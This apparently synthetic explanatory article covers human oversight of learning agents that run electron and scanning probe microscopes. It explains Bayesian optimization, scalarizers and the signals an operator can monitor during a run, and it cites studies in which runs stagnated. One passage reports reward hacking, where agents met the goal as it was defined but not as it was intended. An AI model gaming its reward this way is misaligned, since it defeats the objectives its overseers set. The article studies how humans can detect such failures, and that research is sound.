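# Human oversight of learning agents that run physical instruments: tuning the policy or intervening in execution

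## How a learning agent runs an instrument, and where a human can act on it

A learning agent is software that chooses an instrument's next action and uses the results to adjust how it makes later choices. Such agents now decide where a microscope measures, which sample a laboratory tests next and how a robot arm moves, decisions that trained operators used to make one at a time. Human oversight of these agents means changing the rule the agent uses to choose actions, approving or overruling single actions, or setting limits and leaving the agent to run. Microscopy is a convenient first example because the loop from measurement to decision fits into one session and is simple enough to follow step by step.

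### One run at an electron microscope

Roccapriore, Kalinin and Ziatdinov (2021), in *Physics discovery in nanoplasmonic systems via autonomous experiments*, put an agent in control of a scanning transmission electron microscope (STEM) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A STEM focuses electrons into a fine probe and moves it across a very thin sample to form an image of the sample's structure. It can also hold the probe at one point and record a spectrum of the energy that electrons lose passing through, which carries information about how the material behaves. The image took 16 microseconds per pixel, while each spectrum took 100 milliseconds, about six thousand times as long.

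The sample was a flake of MnPS₃, a layered magnetic material that the electron beam damages easily. The researchers suspected that the flake's edges had a plasmon of their own (a plasmon is a collective oscillation of a material's electrons), at a lower energy than the plasmon in the interior. Spectra at every point would have exposed the whole flake to the beam, so the agent had to find good places to look. The run went as follows:

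1. The microscope took an overview image of 50 by 50 pixels.
2. Software cut the image into overlapping patches, one around each pixel, of about 8 by 8 pixels. Each patch describes the structure around a point where the microscope could take a spectrum.
3. The microscope measured spectra at two or three random points, then parked the beam in a safe spot or blocked it while the computer worked.
4. Software reduced each spectrum to one number. It fitted two peaks to the curve and divided the height of the low-energy peak by the height of the high-energy one.
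5. The agent trained a model on these pairs of patch and number. For every patch without a spectrum, the model then predicted the number and gave an uncertainty.
6. A formula combined prediction and uncertainty into a score, the beam moved to the patch with the highest score, and the microscope took the next spectrum there.

Steps 4 to 6 repeated until the agent had spent its budget of measurements, which the researchers had set at 100.

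Without prior training on other samples, the model predicted the location of the edge plasmon well after 10 to 25 spectra, at most 1% of the available points. The researchers then repeated the experiment using the height of the tallest peak as the number in step 4. That peak came mostly from the interior plasmon, which grows with the thickness of the flake, and this time the probe took most of its measurements on the body of the flake instead of its edge.

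### Objective, reward and surrogate model

The researchers' *objective* was to understand the plasmons in MnPS₃, and no computer could have scored that while the beam was on. *Human-in-the-loop* (Kalinin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an objective as a goal that nobody has formalized, and progress towards it often becomes clear only much later, when other experiments and theory have come together. The paper's example is research on solar-cell materials, where the objective may be as broad as slowing global warming or as narrow as finding a stable material that a factory can make.

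An agent needs a *reward*, a number it can calculate at once that scores an outcome and stands in for the objective. The probe went to the edge when the reward was the peak ratio, and stayed on the flake when the reward was the peak height. A *scalarizer* is a function that turns a measured spectrum or image into such a number at each step. According to *Rewards-based image analysis in microscopy* (2025), all earlier work on automating microscopes with machine learning relies on a reward, stated or implied, such as a clear image when correcting the lenses or the right position when moving single atoms.

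The model in step 5 is a *surrogate model*: it predicts results that nobody has measured and attaches an uncertainty to each. Here it was a *deep kernel learning* model, which has two parts. One is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts an unknown value from known ones according to how similar the points are. A function called the kernel, k(x, x′), gives the similarity of any two points x and x′. Let K be the table of similarities among the measured points, c the list of similarities between a new point and each measured one, y the measured values and s² the noise in them. The prediction μ and its variance σ² are then

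μ = cᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y

σ² = k₀ − cᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹c

where k₀ is the new point's similarity to itself and I is the identity matrix. The prediction is a weighted sum of the values measured so far, with weights that depend on similarity. The variance starts at k₀ and shrinks as the agent measures points that resemble the new one.

On its own, a Gaussian process copes badly with images. A patch of 8 by 8 pixels is a list of 64 numbers, and Roccapriore and colleagues note that the method already scales poorly from about three. The other part of the model is therefore a neural network g, which compresses each patch into a few numbers before the kernel compares them:

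k_DKL(x, x′) = k(g(x), g(x′))

Training fits the network and the kernel together, so the model learns to treat two patches as similar if they tend to give similar spectra, even when they lie at opposite ends of the image. A Gaussian process given only the points' coordinates could not learn this similarity.

The uncertainty estimate deserves some caution. The formula for σ² treats the trained network as fixed, so it leaves out uncertainty about the network's weights, as Kalinin (2026) points out in *Building heterogeneous multistep workflows in automated microscopy*. Retraining after every spectrum also changes the space in which the kernel measures similarity. Both problems are significant when the network has only a handful of spectra to learn from.

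### The policy, and who changes it

The formula in step 6 is an *acquisition function*. It ranks the candidate measurements, and it has to balance places where the model predicts a high reward (exploitation) against places where its predictions are uncertain (exploration). *Bayesian optimization* chooses each measurement this way, using a surrogate model's predictions and uncertainties. The agent's *policy* is the complete rule for choosing the next action from its observations so far, in this case "go to the patch with the highest score". The *experimental trace* is the ordered record of what the microscope measured, where, and with what result.

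Kalinin and colleagues divide policies into static and dynamic. Under a static policy, the scientist settles everything before the run. In one example, a neural network recognizes the atoms in a single layer of molybdenum disulfide, and the beam dwells on chosen sulfur sites to knock out one of the two sulfur atoms at each. The dwell time responds to the detector signal, but the target and the action stay as the scientist defined them. Under a dynamic policy, the agent learns how to earn more reward, either during the run or in earlier training on a simulation. They count Bayesian optimization as dynamic because each measurement changes the model and therefore its ranking of candidate measurements.

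The policy could equally be called static, because the scalarizer and the acquisition function stayed the same from the first spectrum of the MnPS₃ run to the last. In *Building Workflows for Interactive Human in the Loop Automated Experiment*, Pratiush, Roccapriore and colleagues (2024) show the same loop with a policy that the operator sets once, at the start. For oversight, it is more useful to ask who makes the change. New data change the agent's choices without changing the rule behind them, whereas a person who edits the scalarizer or the acquisition function changes the rule itself.

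### Rewards at every step, and rewards that come late

Bayesian optimization needs a reward after every action, and in its usual form it is *myopic*, meaning that it picks whatever looks best right now. Reinforcement learning, the other main family, can work with rewards that arrive only after several steps or at the very end, because it estimates the *value* of a situation, which is the reward the agent can expect to collect from there on. Kalinin and colleagues give the example of a scientist who wants as many sharp images of DNA molecules as possible. The images will be poor unless the microscope is tuned, but tuning produces no images of molecules, so a method that looks only one step ahead would not favor it.

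Kalinin calls the microscopy workflows that choose where to measure "universally myopic", and he built a simulation from an existing set of images and spectra to test an agent that plans ahead. The agent had to divide its time between taking images and taking spectra. An image brought no reward by itself and was useful only if it led to a better spectrum later. Reinforcement learning could handle the task, but it did not clearly beat much simpler controllers. With deep kernel learning and a preference for uncertain points, the trained controller found the strongest response in 8 of 12 runs. A controller that chose largely at random between imaging and measuring found it in 4 of 6. One that alternated between images and spectra found it in 1 of 6, but ended with the lowest prediction error of the three. All of these runs used data from one specimen.

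The preference is also practical, because reinforcement learning needs a lot of data and microscope data are expensive. Bayesian optimization needs far less, although Kalinin and colleagues warn that it easily gets trapped in a local minimum, where the agent keeps returning to one region and misses better ones.

### Why the human's place is in question

An operator could choose every point in this loop by hand, but a fast instrument would stand idle while they decided. Kalinin, Ziatdinov and colleagues (2021), in *Automated and Autonomous Experiment in Electron and Scanning Probe Microscopy*, put the time for a STEM dataset at about a second or less, well below what a person needs to decide what to do next. Some spectral datasets also have too many dimensions for a person to judge directly, so someone must first reduce them to images, usually after the experiment is over.

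How much this matters depends on the instrument. Many scanning probe microscopes, which trace a surface with a sharp tip, need 1 to 10 minutes per image. For scanning tunneling microscopy, one of the slow techniques, Kalinin and colleagues acknowledge that automation would spare the operator tedious work without producing much more data. Besides acquiring data, Kalinin notes, a session includes moving and settling the stage, transferring data, refitting the model and scoring the candidates. *A dynamic Bayesian optimized active recommender system* (2023) reports a live run on an atomic force microscope in which the agent took about 110 measurements in under 30 minutes, or roughly 16 seconds each. A full grid would have taken 15 to 24 hours. A person could probably keep up with one decision every 16 seconds, but only by giving it their full attention.

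Handing everything to the agent also creates a problem, because the reward it maximizes can differ from the intended objective. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects cases of this, usually called reward hacking, in which agents with a fixed goal satisfied the task as its designers had defined it but not as they had meant it. *Roadmap on Deep Learning for Microscopy* (2023) illustrates how much the choice of reward matters with a self-driving car, which will crawl along if rewarded for safety but not if rewarded for time. Choosing a reward for a physical experiment is even harder, because the right one depends on the sample and on what the scientist already suspects about it.

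An experiment can go wrong in this way even without a loophole in the reward. If the Oak Ridge researchers had wanted to measure the edge plasmon but had chosen peak height as the reward, the agent would have worked as designed and still sampled the wrong part of the flake.

Kalinin describes a less visible case, in which the objective is a model that predicts spectra well across the whole sample. Nobody can compute the model's error during the run because the true values at unmeasured points are unknown, so he used the fall in the model's uncertainty as the reward. Afterwards he checked each step against the full dataset. Of the steps that lowered the uncertainty, 48% made the predictions worse with a deep kernel learning model as the surrogate, 50% with a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees), and 70% with a convolutional neural network. He cautions that the check covers one step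 at a time, so choosing uncertain points may still improve the predictions over a long run. Even so, an operator who watched only the reward could not have told the helpful steps from the harmful ones.

### The 2023 proposal

Kalinin and colleagues proposed a division of labour that addresses both difficulties. They started from the July 2023 meeting of the Microscopy Society in Minneapolis. By then, most manufacturers offered or planned a programming interface through which outside software could run the microscope, but hardly anyone used machine learning to make decisions during an experiment. The group concluded that the obstacle was now the design of the workflow, above all the definition of the reward, rather than controls or algorithms. They doubted that full automation was the best answer for the next several years, and compared it with self-driving cars and radiology, where early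 forecasts had not come true.

In a human-in-the-loop automated experiment, the agent controls the beam and acquires images and spectra at machine speed. The operator monitors the run more slowly, through signals such as the agent's learning curve, and tunes the agent. For example, the operator might shift the energy range over which the scalarizer sums a spectrum, or push the acquisition function towards exploration. Each adjustment affects many of the agent's later decisions, so the operator does not have to keep pace with the detector.

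The scheme also lets an operator revise the scalarizer partway through a run, after seeing some spectra. This can help because defining a good reward before the first spectrum requires knowing the material very well, a problem that Pratiush, Barakati and colleagues (2026) call the "scalarizer bottleneck" in *Novelty-Driven Target-Space Discovery in Automated Electron and Scanning Probe Microscopy*. They propose an acquisition function that favors unfamiliar responses, which they say only partly relieves the problem.

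In the caption to their diagram of the proposed scheme, Kalinin and colleagues write that the operator "adjusts the policies of the ML agent, or performs direct interventions". They also suggest that a "guardian angel" module may have to predict and deal with actions that could harm the instrument. They give no rule for when the human should adjust the policies and when to intervene directly.

Kalinin and colleagues call their article an opinion piece, and it contains no test of the scheme. They cite successful deep kernel learning runs, but nobody changed the scalarizer or policy during those runs, so they are evidence for the automated loop and not for the human's part in it. They hope for a gain of 10 to 100 times in research efficiency. Their example of the human's part is the recommender system from the atomic force microscope run, in which a scientist judges the early spectra and the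 agent then continues alone. In 2024 Pratiush and colleagues tested several other interventions, but only on prerecorded data. *Human-in-the-loop interface for Automated experiments in Electron Microscopy, Automated characterization* presents a web tool that lets users change scalarizers and policies while a STEM is running.

### Tuning the policy, intervening in execution, supervising now and then

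A human can take part in a run like the one on MnPS₃ in three ways. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Arrangement | What the human does | Who picks the next measurement | Example with the MnPS₃ flake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy tuning | Changes the reward, the rule or the search space that governs later actions | The agent | The operator replaces the peak ratio with the peak height after 20 spectra |
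| Execution intervention | Approves, vetoes, replaces or stops a particular action or plan | The agent proposes, and the human can overrule it | The operator moves the probe away from a spot that the beam has damaged |
| Occasional supervision | Sets limits, then steps in when called or at set times | The agent | The operator comes back after 100 spectra, or sooner if the software reports that the sample is drifting |

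Policy tuning affects every later step, so it still helps if it comes late. If the operator changes the scalarizer ten spectra late, only those ten spectra are lost. An execution intervention must come before the instrument finishes the action. Some systems guarantee this with an *approval gate*, a point at which both the agent and the instrument wait for a human's consent. Occasional supervision describes how long the agent runs unattended, and a supervisor who steps in may tune the policy, overrule an action or end the run. An *interlock*, which is separate from all these arrangements, is hardware or low-level software that blocks unsafe commands, whether they come from the agent or a person.

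The actual MnPS₃ run came closest to occasional supervision, since the researchers chose a criterion and a budget and then let the agent work. The agent in *Hierarchical automation of scanning probe microscopy through agentic orchestration and algorithmic control* (2026) had considerably more autonomy. It received a single instruction, to determine how the local domain structure of a ferroelectric material affects the switching of its polarization. (Domains are regions in which the polarization points the same way.) Nobody specified where to measure, by what criteria, with what voltage waveform or when to stop. The agent adjusted the voltage early in the run, then held it constant to keep the measurements comparable, and stopped before it reached its hard cap. Humans supplied the instruction with a line or two of context, the instrument's starting configuration, and the cap.

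The boundaries between the arrangements are blurry. People often call a change of reward a change of policy. Kalinin and colleagues do so in the recommender system, where "policy" refers to the target spectrum defined by the scientist's judgements of early spectra. Pratiush and colleagues (2024) distinguish "scalarizer intervention" from "policy intervention". Both count as policy tuning, since the agent still picks each measurement. But a new scalarizer changes the score of every spectrum already in the trace, so the agent has to relearn from the old data, while a new acquisition function changes only where the agent goes next.

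Approval of a whole plan is harder to classify. An operator who approves a list of twenty points approves twenty actions at once, which is clearly execution intervention. But a plan can also contain conditions, such as repeating a measurement if the signal is weak and otherwise moving to the next domain. An operator who approves that plan accepts a rule for choosing actions, which is a policy. This still counts as execution intervention because the operator is deciding on one plan at a particular moment, but the more conditions the plan contains, the closer approving it comes to setting the policy.

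## What the operator monitors during a run

An operator who leaves each measurement to the agent still has to judge whether the search is going well, early enough for a change of policy to matter. Good rewards are weak evidence of this, because an agent can collect them in one part of a sample and miss the rest. Researchers at Oak Ridge and the University of Tennessee have proposed four signals that software can plot during the run: the model's uncertainty across the whole sample, its uncertainty about the next point, the path of the probe across the sample, and the path through a map of the structures in the image.

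### The replayed experiments

In *Explainability and human intervention in autonomous scanning probe microscopy*, Liu, Ziatdinov and colleagues (2023) worked with a thin film of lead titanate (PbTiO₃), a ferroelectric. The polarization lies in the plane of the film in its *a* domains and points out of the plane in its *c* domains. A scanning probe microscope had already imaged the film and recorded a hysteresis loop at every point of a grid. Each loop shows how the local polarization changes as the voltage rises and falls.

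The researchers let a deep kernel learning agent explore this recording as if it were a live sample. The agent had the image from the start, and whenever it chose a point it received the stored loop for that point. The scalarizer was the area of the loop. The agent ran for 200 steps with each of three acquisition functions:

- *Expected improvement* scores a point by how far it is likely to beat the best value so far. Raising a margin called ξ makes the agent more exploratory.
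- *Upper confidence bound* adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the prediction, μ + βσ, so a larger β means more exploration.
- *Maximum uncertainty* uses only the uncertainty and picks the point where σ is highest.

In *Building workflows for an interactive human-in-the-loop automated experiment (hAE) in STEM-EELS*, the published version of their 2024 preprint, Pratiush, Roccapriore and colleagues (2025) did the same with an electron microscope's recording of indium oxide nanoparticles doped with fluorine and tin. They varied the size of the image patches (5, 10 or 15 pixels across, at about 5 nanometers per pixel), the acquisition function, and the values of ξ and β. They also defined three scalarizers, each of which sums the spectrum over a different energy range to pick out a different plasmon: one that extends over the whole cluster of particles, one at the particles' edges, and one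 in their interiors.

In *Unraveling the Impact of Initial Choices and In-Loop Interventions on Learning Dynamics*, Slautin, Liu and colleagues (2024) investigated how often runs fail, which neither earlier study set out to count. They reused the lead titanate recording, again with loop area as the scalarizer. They started each run from five points and examined the first 50 steps.

With a recording, researchers can run many agents on the same sample and compare their choices with the true values everywhere. But nothing in a recording drifts or suffers beam damage, and Pratiush and colleagues acknowledge that real runs always involve both.

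### The learning curve

The learning curve plots the mean of the model's uncertainties σ over all M patches in the image against the number of measurements n:

Uₙ = (1/M) Σⱼ σₙ(xⱼ)

A band around the curve shows the spread across patches. The curve requires only the model's own output, so the operator can see it in real time.

In the lead titanate replays, a smooth fall in mean uncertainty was a symptom of a stuck run. Slautin and colleagues found two patterns, which they call "normal" and "exploratory stagnation". In a normal run, the mean uncertainty trended downwards but fluctuated a lot, especially in the early steps, and a few patches kept showing very high uncertainty, which they attributed to encounters with rare structures. In a stagnating run, the mean fell steadily with little variation while the agent kept measuring around the same few spots. Both patterns occurred with all three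 acquisition functions.

The variance of a Gaussian process depends on the similarities between points and on the noise, but not on the measured values. As long as the kernel stays the same, another spectrum can therefore only lower the uncertainty or leave it unchanged. The mean uncertainty can rise only when refitting changes the network or the kernel. Jumps in the curve therefore suggest that new spectra are changing the model, while a smooth fall may mean that the agent keeps measuring spectra similar to those it already has.

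Pratiush and colleagues, by contrast, treat low variation in the curve as a sign of stable and reliable learning. Their curves took several shapes, including a fast drop followed by a plateau, a roughly exponential fall, and a fall broken by sudden jumps. Their example of a good curve comes from a run that used maximum uncertainty as its acquisition function. That choice may explain part of the disagreement, since Slautin and colleagues found that healthy runs gave a steadier curve with maximum uncertainty than with the other two functions. An operator would need to know what a normal curve looks like for the acquisition function in use. Even then, a smooth curve under maximum uncertainty is hard to interpret, because runs also got stuck with that function.

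In the 200-step runs, Liu and colleagues found that the spread was small at first, grew in the middle as the model encountered new kinds of behavior, and shrank again in the second half. With expected improvement, the curve had a clear bend, which they take as the discovery of a new type of behavior. Judging by the fall in uncertainty, they also report that the model learned faster with expected improvement and upper confidence bound than with maximum uncertainty. This is odd because maximum uncertainty is the only one of the three that always samples the least certain point. A fast fall in uncertainty may reflect narrow sampling as much as good learning.

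A falling uncertainty curve is also weak evidence that the agent is choosing points better than chance. Slautin and colleagues ran 15 simulations in which the agent picked its points at random, and at first the uncertainty fell as quickly as under Bayesian optimization. They warn that the mean uncertainty early in a run is not a direct measure of efficiency. Kalinin's later comparison of falling uncertainty with true error supports this warning.

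Between 10% and 25% of the runs stagnated, and changing how the researchers picked the five starting points made no notable difference. Stagnation could last more than 30 steps, over half of a 50-spectrum budget, apparently until the agent had used up the points around the trap.

### The uncertainty at the next point

Once the acquisition function has chosen the next point, the software can plot the model's uncertainty there, σₙ(xₙ₊₁), before the probe moves. Pratiush and colleagues call this plot the monitoring curve. The learning curve, by contrast, averages over thousands of points that the agent may never visit.

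The meaning of the uncertainty at the agent's next measurement point depends on the acquisition function. With maximum uncertainty, the value is the highest uncertainty anywhere on the sample. With expected improvement, a low value may mean that the agent is deliberately returning to a promising area. In general, Slautin and colleagues expect the uncertainty to decline while the agent keeps learning similar features and to jump when it meets something new, so the trace should show jumps when the run is going well and settle at a low level when the agent is stuck.

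In practice the trace is very noisy. Pratiush and colleagues think this is because many nanoparticle arrangements give almost the same scalarizer value, so many candidate points score about equally and small changes in the model send the probe somewhere else. Liu and colleagues saw the same noise on the ferroelectric film when they plotted the predicted value at the next point with its uncertainty. Their agent was looking for low scalarizer values, and they could see progress only in the bottom edge of the scatter, which moved down over the run. A single reading therefore means very little, and an operator would have to watch the trend over many steps.

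It is unclear whether high or low uncertainty is a good sign. Of the settings that Pratiush and colleagues tried, ξ = 0.08 gave the highest mean uncertainty over all patches and the highest uncertainty at the next point. They call the latter maximum "non-desirable", yet their example of a successful run used ξ = 0.08, and their summary describes the settings highlighted in these comparisons as optimal. If stuck runs have low uncertainty, as the lead titanate replays suggest, the high values may have been a good sign.

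Liu and colleagues also plotted the true value at each chosen point next to the prediction. An operator can make the same comparison during a live run, since the spectrum arrives a moment after the prediction, and it is the only direct check on the model's error available at that stage. However, it covers only the points the agent chose to measure. An agent that stays in one familiar area will predict the next spectrum well but may still be badly wrong about the rest of the sample.

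### The path across the sample

The operator can also look at where the probe has been. Software draws the measured points on the overview image and colors them in the order they were taken, and the operator can interpret the plot without a model. In Slautin and colleagues' normal runs, the points spread over the whole image, with minor clustering under expected improvement and upper confidence bound. In the stuck runs, they gathered around a few spots.

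Clusters can have other causes. Liu and colleagues note that if all the points lie in one part of the image, the instrument may be responsible, for example because sample tilt has affected the signal. Clusters can also be the discovery the scientist hoped for. When the agent used expected improvement or upper confidence bound, many of its points on the ferroelectric film lay on the boundaries between large *a* and *c* domains. It took few measurements in the fine stripes of alternating domains, although these cover most of the surface. Liu and colleagues conclude that the property of interest is weak in the stripes. That may well be right, but the same pattern would appear if a few early loops had wrongly led the agent to avoid the stripes.

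Pratiush and colleagues tried to reduce the path to a single number, its total length:

L = Σᵢ √((xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁)² + (yᵢ − yᵢ₊₁)²)

The sum runs over about 100 steps. They show two runs with expected improvement. One had patches of 5 pixels and ξ = 0.08, and its path came to 1,642 units, the shortest of the settings they compared. The other had patches of 10 pixels and ξ = 0.02, and its path was half as long again, at 2,495 units. (The units are a scaled score and not a physical distance.)

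Pratiush and colleagues interpret these numbers differently in the preprint and the published paper. In the preprint, they described the path of 1,642 units as "more direct or constrained" and the path of 2,495 units as a broader search that might avoid local optima, even though the caption to the same figure mentioned one run exploring an edge and the other getting stuck. In the published paper, they state that the run of 1,642 units moved successfully through the regions with plasmons. The run of 2,495 units got stuck in the vacuum around the particles, where nobody would expect to find the property. A few lines later, however, they repeat the claim that the longer distance suggests a more exploratory search.

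An agent can travel a long way while visiting few distinct places, so path length does not measure coverage. An agent that jumps back and forth between two clusters 25 units apart travels about 2,500 units in 100 steps but learns about only two places. Another that follows the edge of a particle in 100 steps of 16 units travels only 1,600 units but sees somewhere new each time. Counting the distinct regions visited, or measuring how far each new point lies from the nearest old one, would distinguish these cases better than total length does. The operator can see the difference immediately on the map of points over the image, which is a good reason to keep the map on screen even if the software also reports a number.

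The two runs differ in both patch size and ξ, so comparing them cannot show which setting caused the trouble. Pratiush and colleagues report that the agent got stuck more often with small patches, particularly with maximum uncertainty, but in their two example runs, the one with larger patches failed. They found no patch size, acquisition function or parameter value that reliably kept the agent out of local minima across all the combinations. They also doubt that tuning on recorded data would carry over to a different material, or even to another sample of a similar one. This is their main argument for having someone watch the run and change its settings as it proceeds.

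### The path through latent space

Points far apart on the sample can show the same structure, so a path that covers the whole image may include only one kind of feature. To detect this, the researchers draw a second map in which points are farther apart the more different they look.

They make it with a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses each image patch into a few numbers, the latent variables, and the decoder approximately rebuilds the patch from them. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and also keeps the latent variables close to a bell-shaped distribution, which tends to place similar patches near each other. With two latent variables, every patch becomes a point on a flat map, the latent space. Both groups used a version that handles rotation separately, so a domain wall running north to south appears at about the same place on the map as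 one running east to west.

The network in deep kernel learning also compresses patches into a latent space, but that space changes with every refit. The autoencoder needs only the overview image, so the software can train it before the first spectrum is taken, and the map of its latent space then stays fixed for the whole run. Each patch is highlighted on this map as the agent measures it, against a background that shows how common each kind of structure is in the image.

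Slautin and colleagues found that in normal runs, the agent's choices were densest where patches were most common. In stuck runs, the agent chose points at the edge of the map and none in the crowded center. It got trapped at the same points in every stuck run, so the cause seems to be how the acquisition functions score those structures rather than unlucky starting points.

Liu and colleagues saw something similar in the same recording and did not consider it a problem. With all three acquisition functions, their agent sampled the part of the map that corresponds to walls between *a* and *c* domains and never sampled the central peak, which holds the most common structure, the dense stripes. They attribute this to there being more to learn near a domain wall, where strain, defects and the wall itself all affect the material. Both readings may be correct for their own runs, but the operator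 cannot tell from an empty center alone whether the agent has found something interesting or has stopped looking. Whether the gap is a problem also depends on the objective. Neglecting the most common structure may be efficient if the scientist wants the extreme values, but a model that has to predict loops everywhere needs data from it.

Patch size also affects how measurements cluster in latent space. On the nanoparticles, Pratiush and colleagues found one cluster with patches of 5 pixels, two main clusters with 10, and several with 15, and the agent appeared to jump from one to another. With the smallest patches, one of the two latent variables hardly varied, which suggests that such patches contain too little information to tell structures apart. A single cluster could therefore mean either that the latent space separates structures poorly or that the agent is stuck.

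Whatever the patch size, the autoencoder learns from images alone, so it puts patches that look alike in the same place, even if their spectra are very different. The axes also have no guaranteed physical meaning at any patch size. Slautin and colleagues could only speculate that one of their axes followed the overall strength of the response and the other followed the contrast of domains and walls.

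### Live, final and complete models

Both groups compare the agent's model at each step with versions of it that know more.

- The *live model* is the one the agent is using. After step n it has learned from the first n spectra and nothing else.
- The *final model* has learned from every spectrum in the run, 200 of them in the ferroelectric study.
- The *complete model* has learned from every point on the sample, including all those that the agent never measured.

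Liu and colleagues use the final model to look back over the run, in what they call regret analysis. For each patch they subtract the final model's prediction from the live one:

Regretᵢ = Predictionᵢ(live) − Predictionᵢ(final)

Liu and colleagues plot the mean regret over all patches, with a band for the spread. Regret here is how much a prediction would still change by the end of the run, whereas in most writing on Bayesian optimization it is the gap between the value an agent found and the best value available. The curve for the ferroelectric film was noisy, but they could still identify the stage at which the model learned most.

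The mean can be near zero even when the live model has large errors, because overestimates on some patches cancel underestimates on others. A more serious problem is that regret always ends at zero, because by then the live model has become the final model. If an agent spends the whole run in one spot, the live and final models both lack data from the rest of the sample, so regret can shrink quickly and look excellent. Only a comparison with the complete model would reveal the failure, but that requires measuring the entire sample, which would make the agent unnecessary.

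### What the agent would have measured under another scalarizer

The agent bases its decisions on one number per spectrum, but the microscope stores the whole curve. The software can therefore apply a different scalarizer to the stored spectra and work out where the agent would have gone next. An operator who is thinking of changing the reward can use this to preview the effect before committing to the change.

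The preview is valid for only one step. Liu and colleagues explain in their preprint, *Post-Experiment Forensics and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2023), that a different choice at one step would have led to a different patch at the next, and the trace contains no spectrum from that patch. In a replay, the researchers could continue along the alternative path, but at a live microscope the only way to follow it is to make the change.

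Pratiush and colleagues show that even one step can be informative. When they smoothly varied the limits of the energy range in their scalarizer, the proposed next points fell into several separate clusters on the sample. So a slight change to the reward can send the probe to a very different place, which the operator would want to know beforehand.

Data collected for one purpose may also serve another. Liu and colleagues trained new models on the points their agent had chosen by loop area, to predict either the height of the loop or its coercive field, which is roughly the voltage needed to reverse the polarization. At each step they compared the predicted map with the true one, using a standard image-similarity score. The score for loop height changed over the steps much as it did for loop area, while the score for coercive field changed slightly differently. The researchers explain that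 area and height both come from the polarization that remains when the voltage is off, while the coercive field depends on other mechanisms. An operator could conclude that switching from area to height would waste little of the earlier data, but this test needs the true map, so it can only be done in replays.

### Which signals exist when

| What the operator could look at | When it exists |
|---|---|
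| Overview image, and the latent map of all its patches | Before the first spectrum |
| Live model, learning curve, uncertainty at the next point, path across the sample, path through latent space | During the run |
| Next point under a different scalarizer | During the run, one step ahead, if the software keeps the full spectra |
| Final model, regret, and a latent map made from the measured patches alone | After the run, or provisionally during a pause |
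| Complete model, true error across the sample, likeness of predicted and true maps | Only when someone has already measured every point |

Liu and colleagues list regret as available both during and after the run, although it relies on the final model, which does not exist until the run ends. They note that software can update all of the retrospective tools during the experiment, and they recommend looking at them during a pause, when the operator has time to interpret them and tune the policy. At a pause, regret uses the current model in place of the final one, so it shows how much the predictions have changed so far but not how much they have yet to change.

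The signals that would resolve most of the ambiguities are all in the bottom row. With the true map, a researcher can check whether the stripes on the lead titanate film are uninteresting, or whether a smooth learning curve comes with good predictions. An operator at a live microscope has to infer this from signals that can often be read in two ways, so it makes sense to check whether they agree. A smooth curve, a tight cluster on the sample and a tight cluster in latent space are much stronger evidence together than any one of them alone. The operator can then change the scalarizer or the acquisition function, or choose some points by hand.

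### When the measurement itself is wrong

All four signals start from the overview image and the scalarizer's output, so none of them can show a problem that the scalarizer has already discarded. If a peak shifts out of the energy range that the scalarizer sums, the agent receives a low number and learns that the location is uninteresting. It might still be exploring very well by every measure on the screen. *Beyond Scalar Objectives*, a paper on autonomous microscopy, argues more broadly that a single number chosen in advance can miss subtle phenomena that an expert would notice in the full data.

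A bad measurement can go unnoticed in the same way. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes an agent in a self-driving laboratory that ran chemical reactions overnight and received results about once an hour. The first experiment returned a yield of exactly zero, and the automatic analysis marked it as passing. Either no product had formed, or the software had failed to find a clear enough peak in the part of the spectrum it searched. The agent investigated only after the operator prompted it. It retrieved the raw signal and the processed spectrum, estimated the noise, and confirmed from the settings that the instrument had carried out the intended 32 scans.

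A plot of the yield would have shown a perfectly ordinary bad result. What raised the question was that the number was suspiciously round and that a person thought to ask about it. An operator should therefore be able to open the spectrum behind any point on the display, and has reason to do so for the extreme values, on which the agent's later choices depend most. (Language-model agents such as this one also leave written logs, which present difficulties of their own.)

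### Whether the displays help anyone

The evidence for these signals comes from completed runs, which researchers examined knowing the outcomes. Slautin and colleagues identified stagnation by inspecting curves and traces after 50 steps. They give no false-alarm rate and no threshold that an operator could apply at step 15. When they tested interventions, they made them after step 20 in every run, whatever its curve looked like, so the tests do not show that anyone could have recognized the stuck runs in time. Some stuck runs also recovered without intervention, one of them after about 40 steps, which makes it harder to say when an alarm would have been correct.

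No study seems to have tested whether operators with such displays notice a stuck or misdirected run sooner than operators without them, though work from 2025 and 2026 addresses related questions. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) studied how well people work with a Bayesian optimizer when it explains its recommendations. They asked 213 people recruited online to adjust a simulated egg cooker with up to six settings until it produced a perfect soft-boiled egg. Participants had five attempts per egg, and the optimizer's suggested settings were partly wrong. The explanation indicated which settings to leave alone and gave a range for the others.

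Without explanations, the participants succeeded with 185 of 639 eggs (29%). With explanations, they succeeded with 344 of 639 (54%) and needed fewer attempts. The format of the explanation (bar chart, list of rules or text) made no significant difference. Everyone cooked without explanations first, so practice may account for some of the improvement, although the researchers varied the eggs to limit this.

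The result gives some support to the idea that people tune better when they can see part of the optimizer's model, but it does not carry over easily to a microscope. The explanations narrowed down where the answer lay, which a learning curve does not do. Participants also learned after every attempt whether the egg was over- or undercooked, while an operator watching a stuck run gets no such feedback. Chakraborty and colleagues also found that explanations raised people's trust in the system. That is welcome when the system deserves it, but a reassuring display, such as a smoothly falling learning curve, could delay the discovery of a stuck run.

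Developers of newer agent systems have built displays of this kind but have not yet measured their effect. *AlphaLab* (2026) describes a group of language-model agents that research optimization problems in software, with no physical instrument. The system's dashboard shows a ranking that refreshes every ten seconds and a card for each experiment, which moves through nine columns from "to implement" to "done" or "cancelled". The developers are trying out ways for a person to suggest experiments or veto proposals, but they have not yet run controlled experiments to measure the effect.

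The existing recordings would be enough for a first test with microscope operators. Researchers could show operators the first 20 steps of runs whose outcome is already known, some with the curves and maps and some with only the reward, and count how many stuck runs the operators catch and how many healthy ones they interrupt. The test would not measure the lapses of attention that come with hours of watching, but it would give the first figures on whether the curves and maps are useful to operators.

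## Changing what the agent looks for

An operator who decides that the agent is looking for the wrong thing can change the reward and still leave the choice of points to the agent. The simplest case is a scalarizer that sums a spectrum S over a band of energies E:

y = ∫ S(E) dE, from E₁ to E₂

The operator can shift either limit slightly or move the whole band to another peak. In the indium oxide nanoparticles that Pratiush and colleagues studied, moving the band switches the agent's target from plasmons at the particles' edges to plasmons in their interiors.

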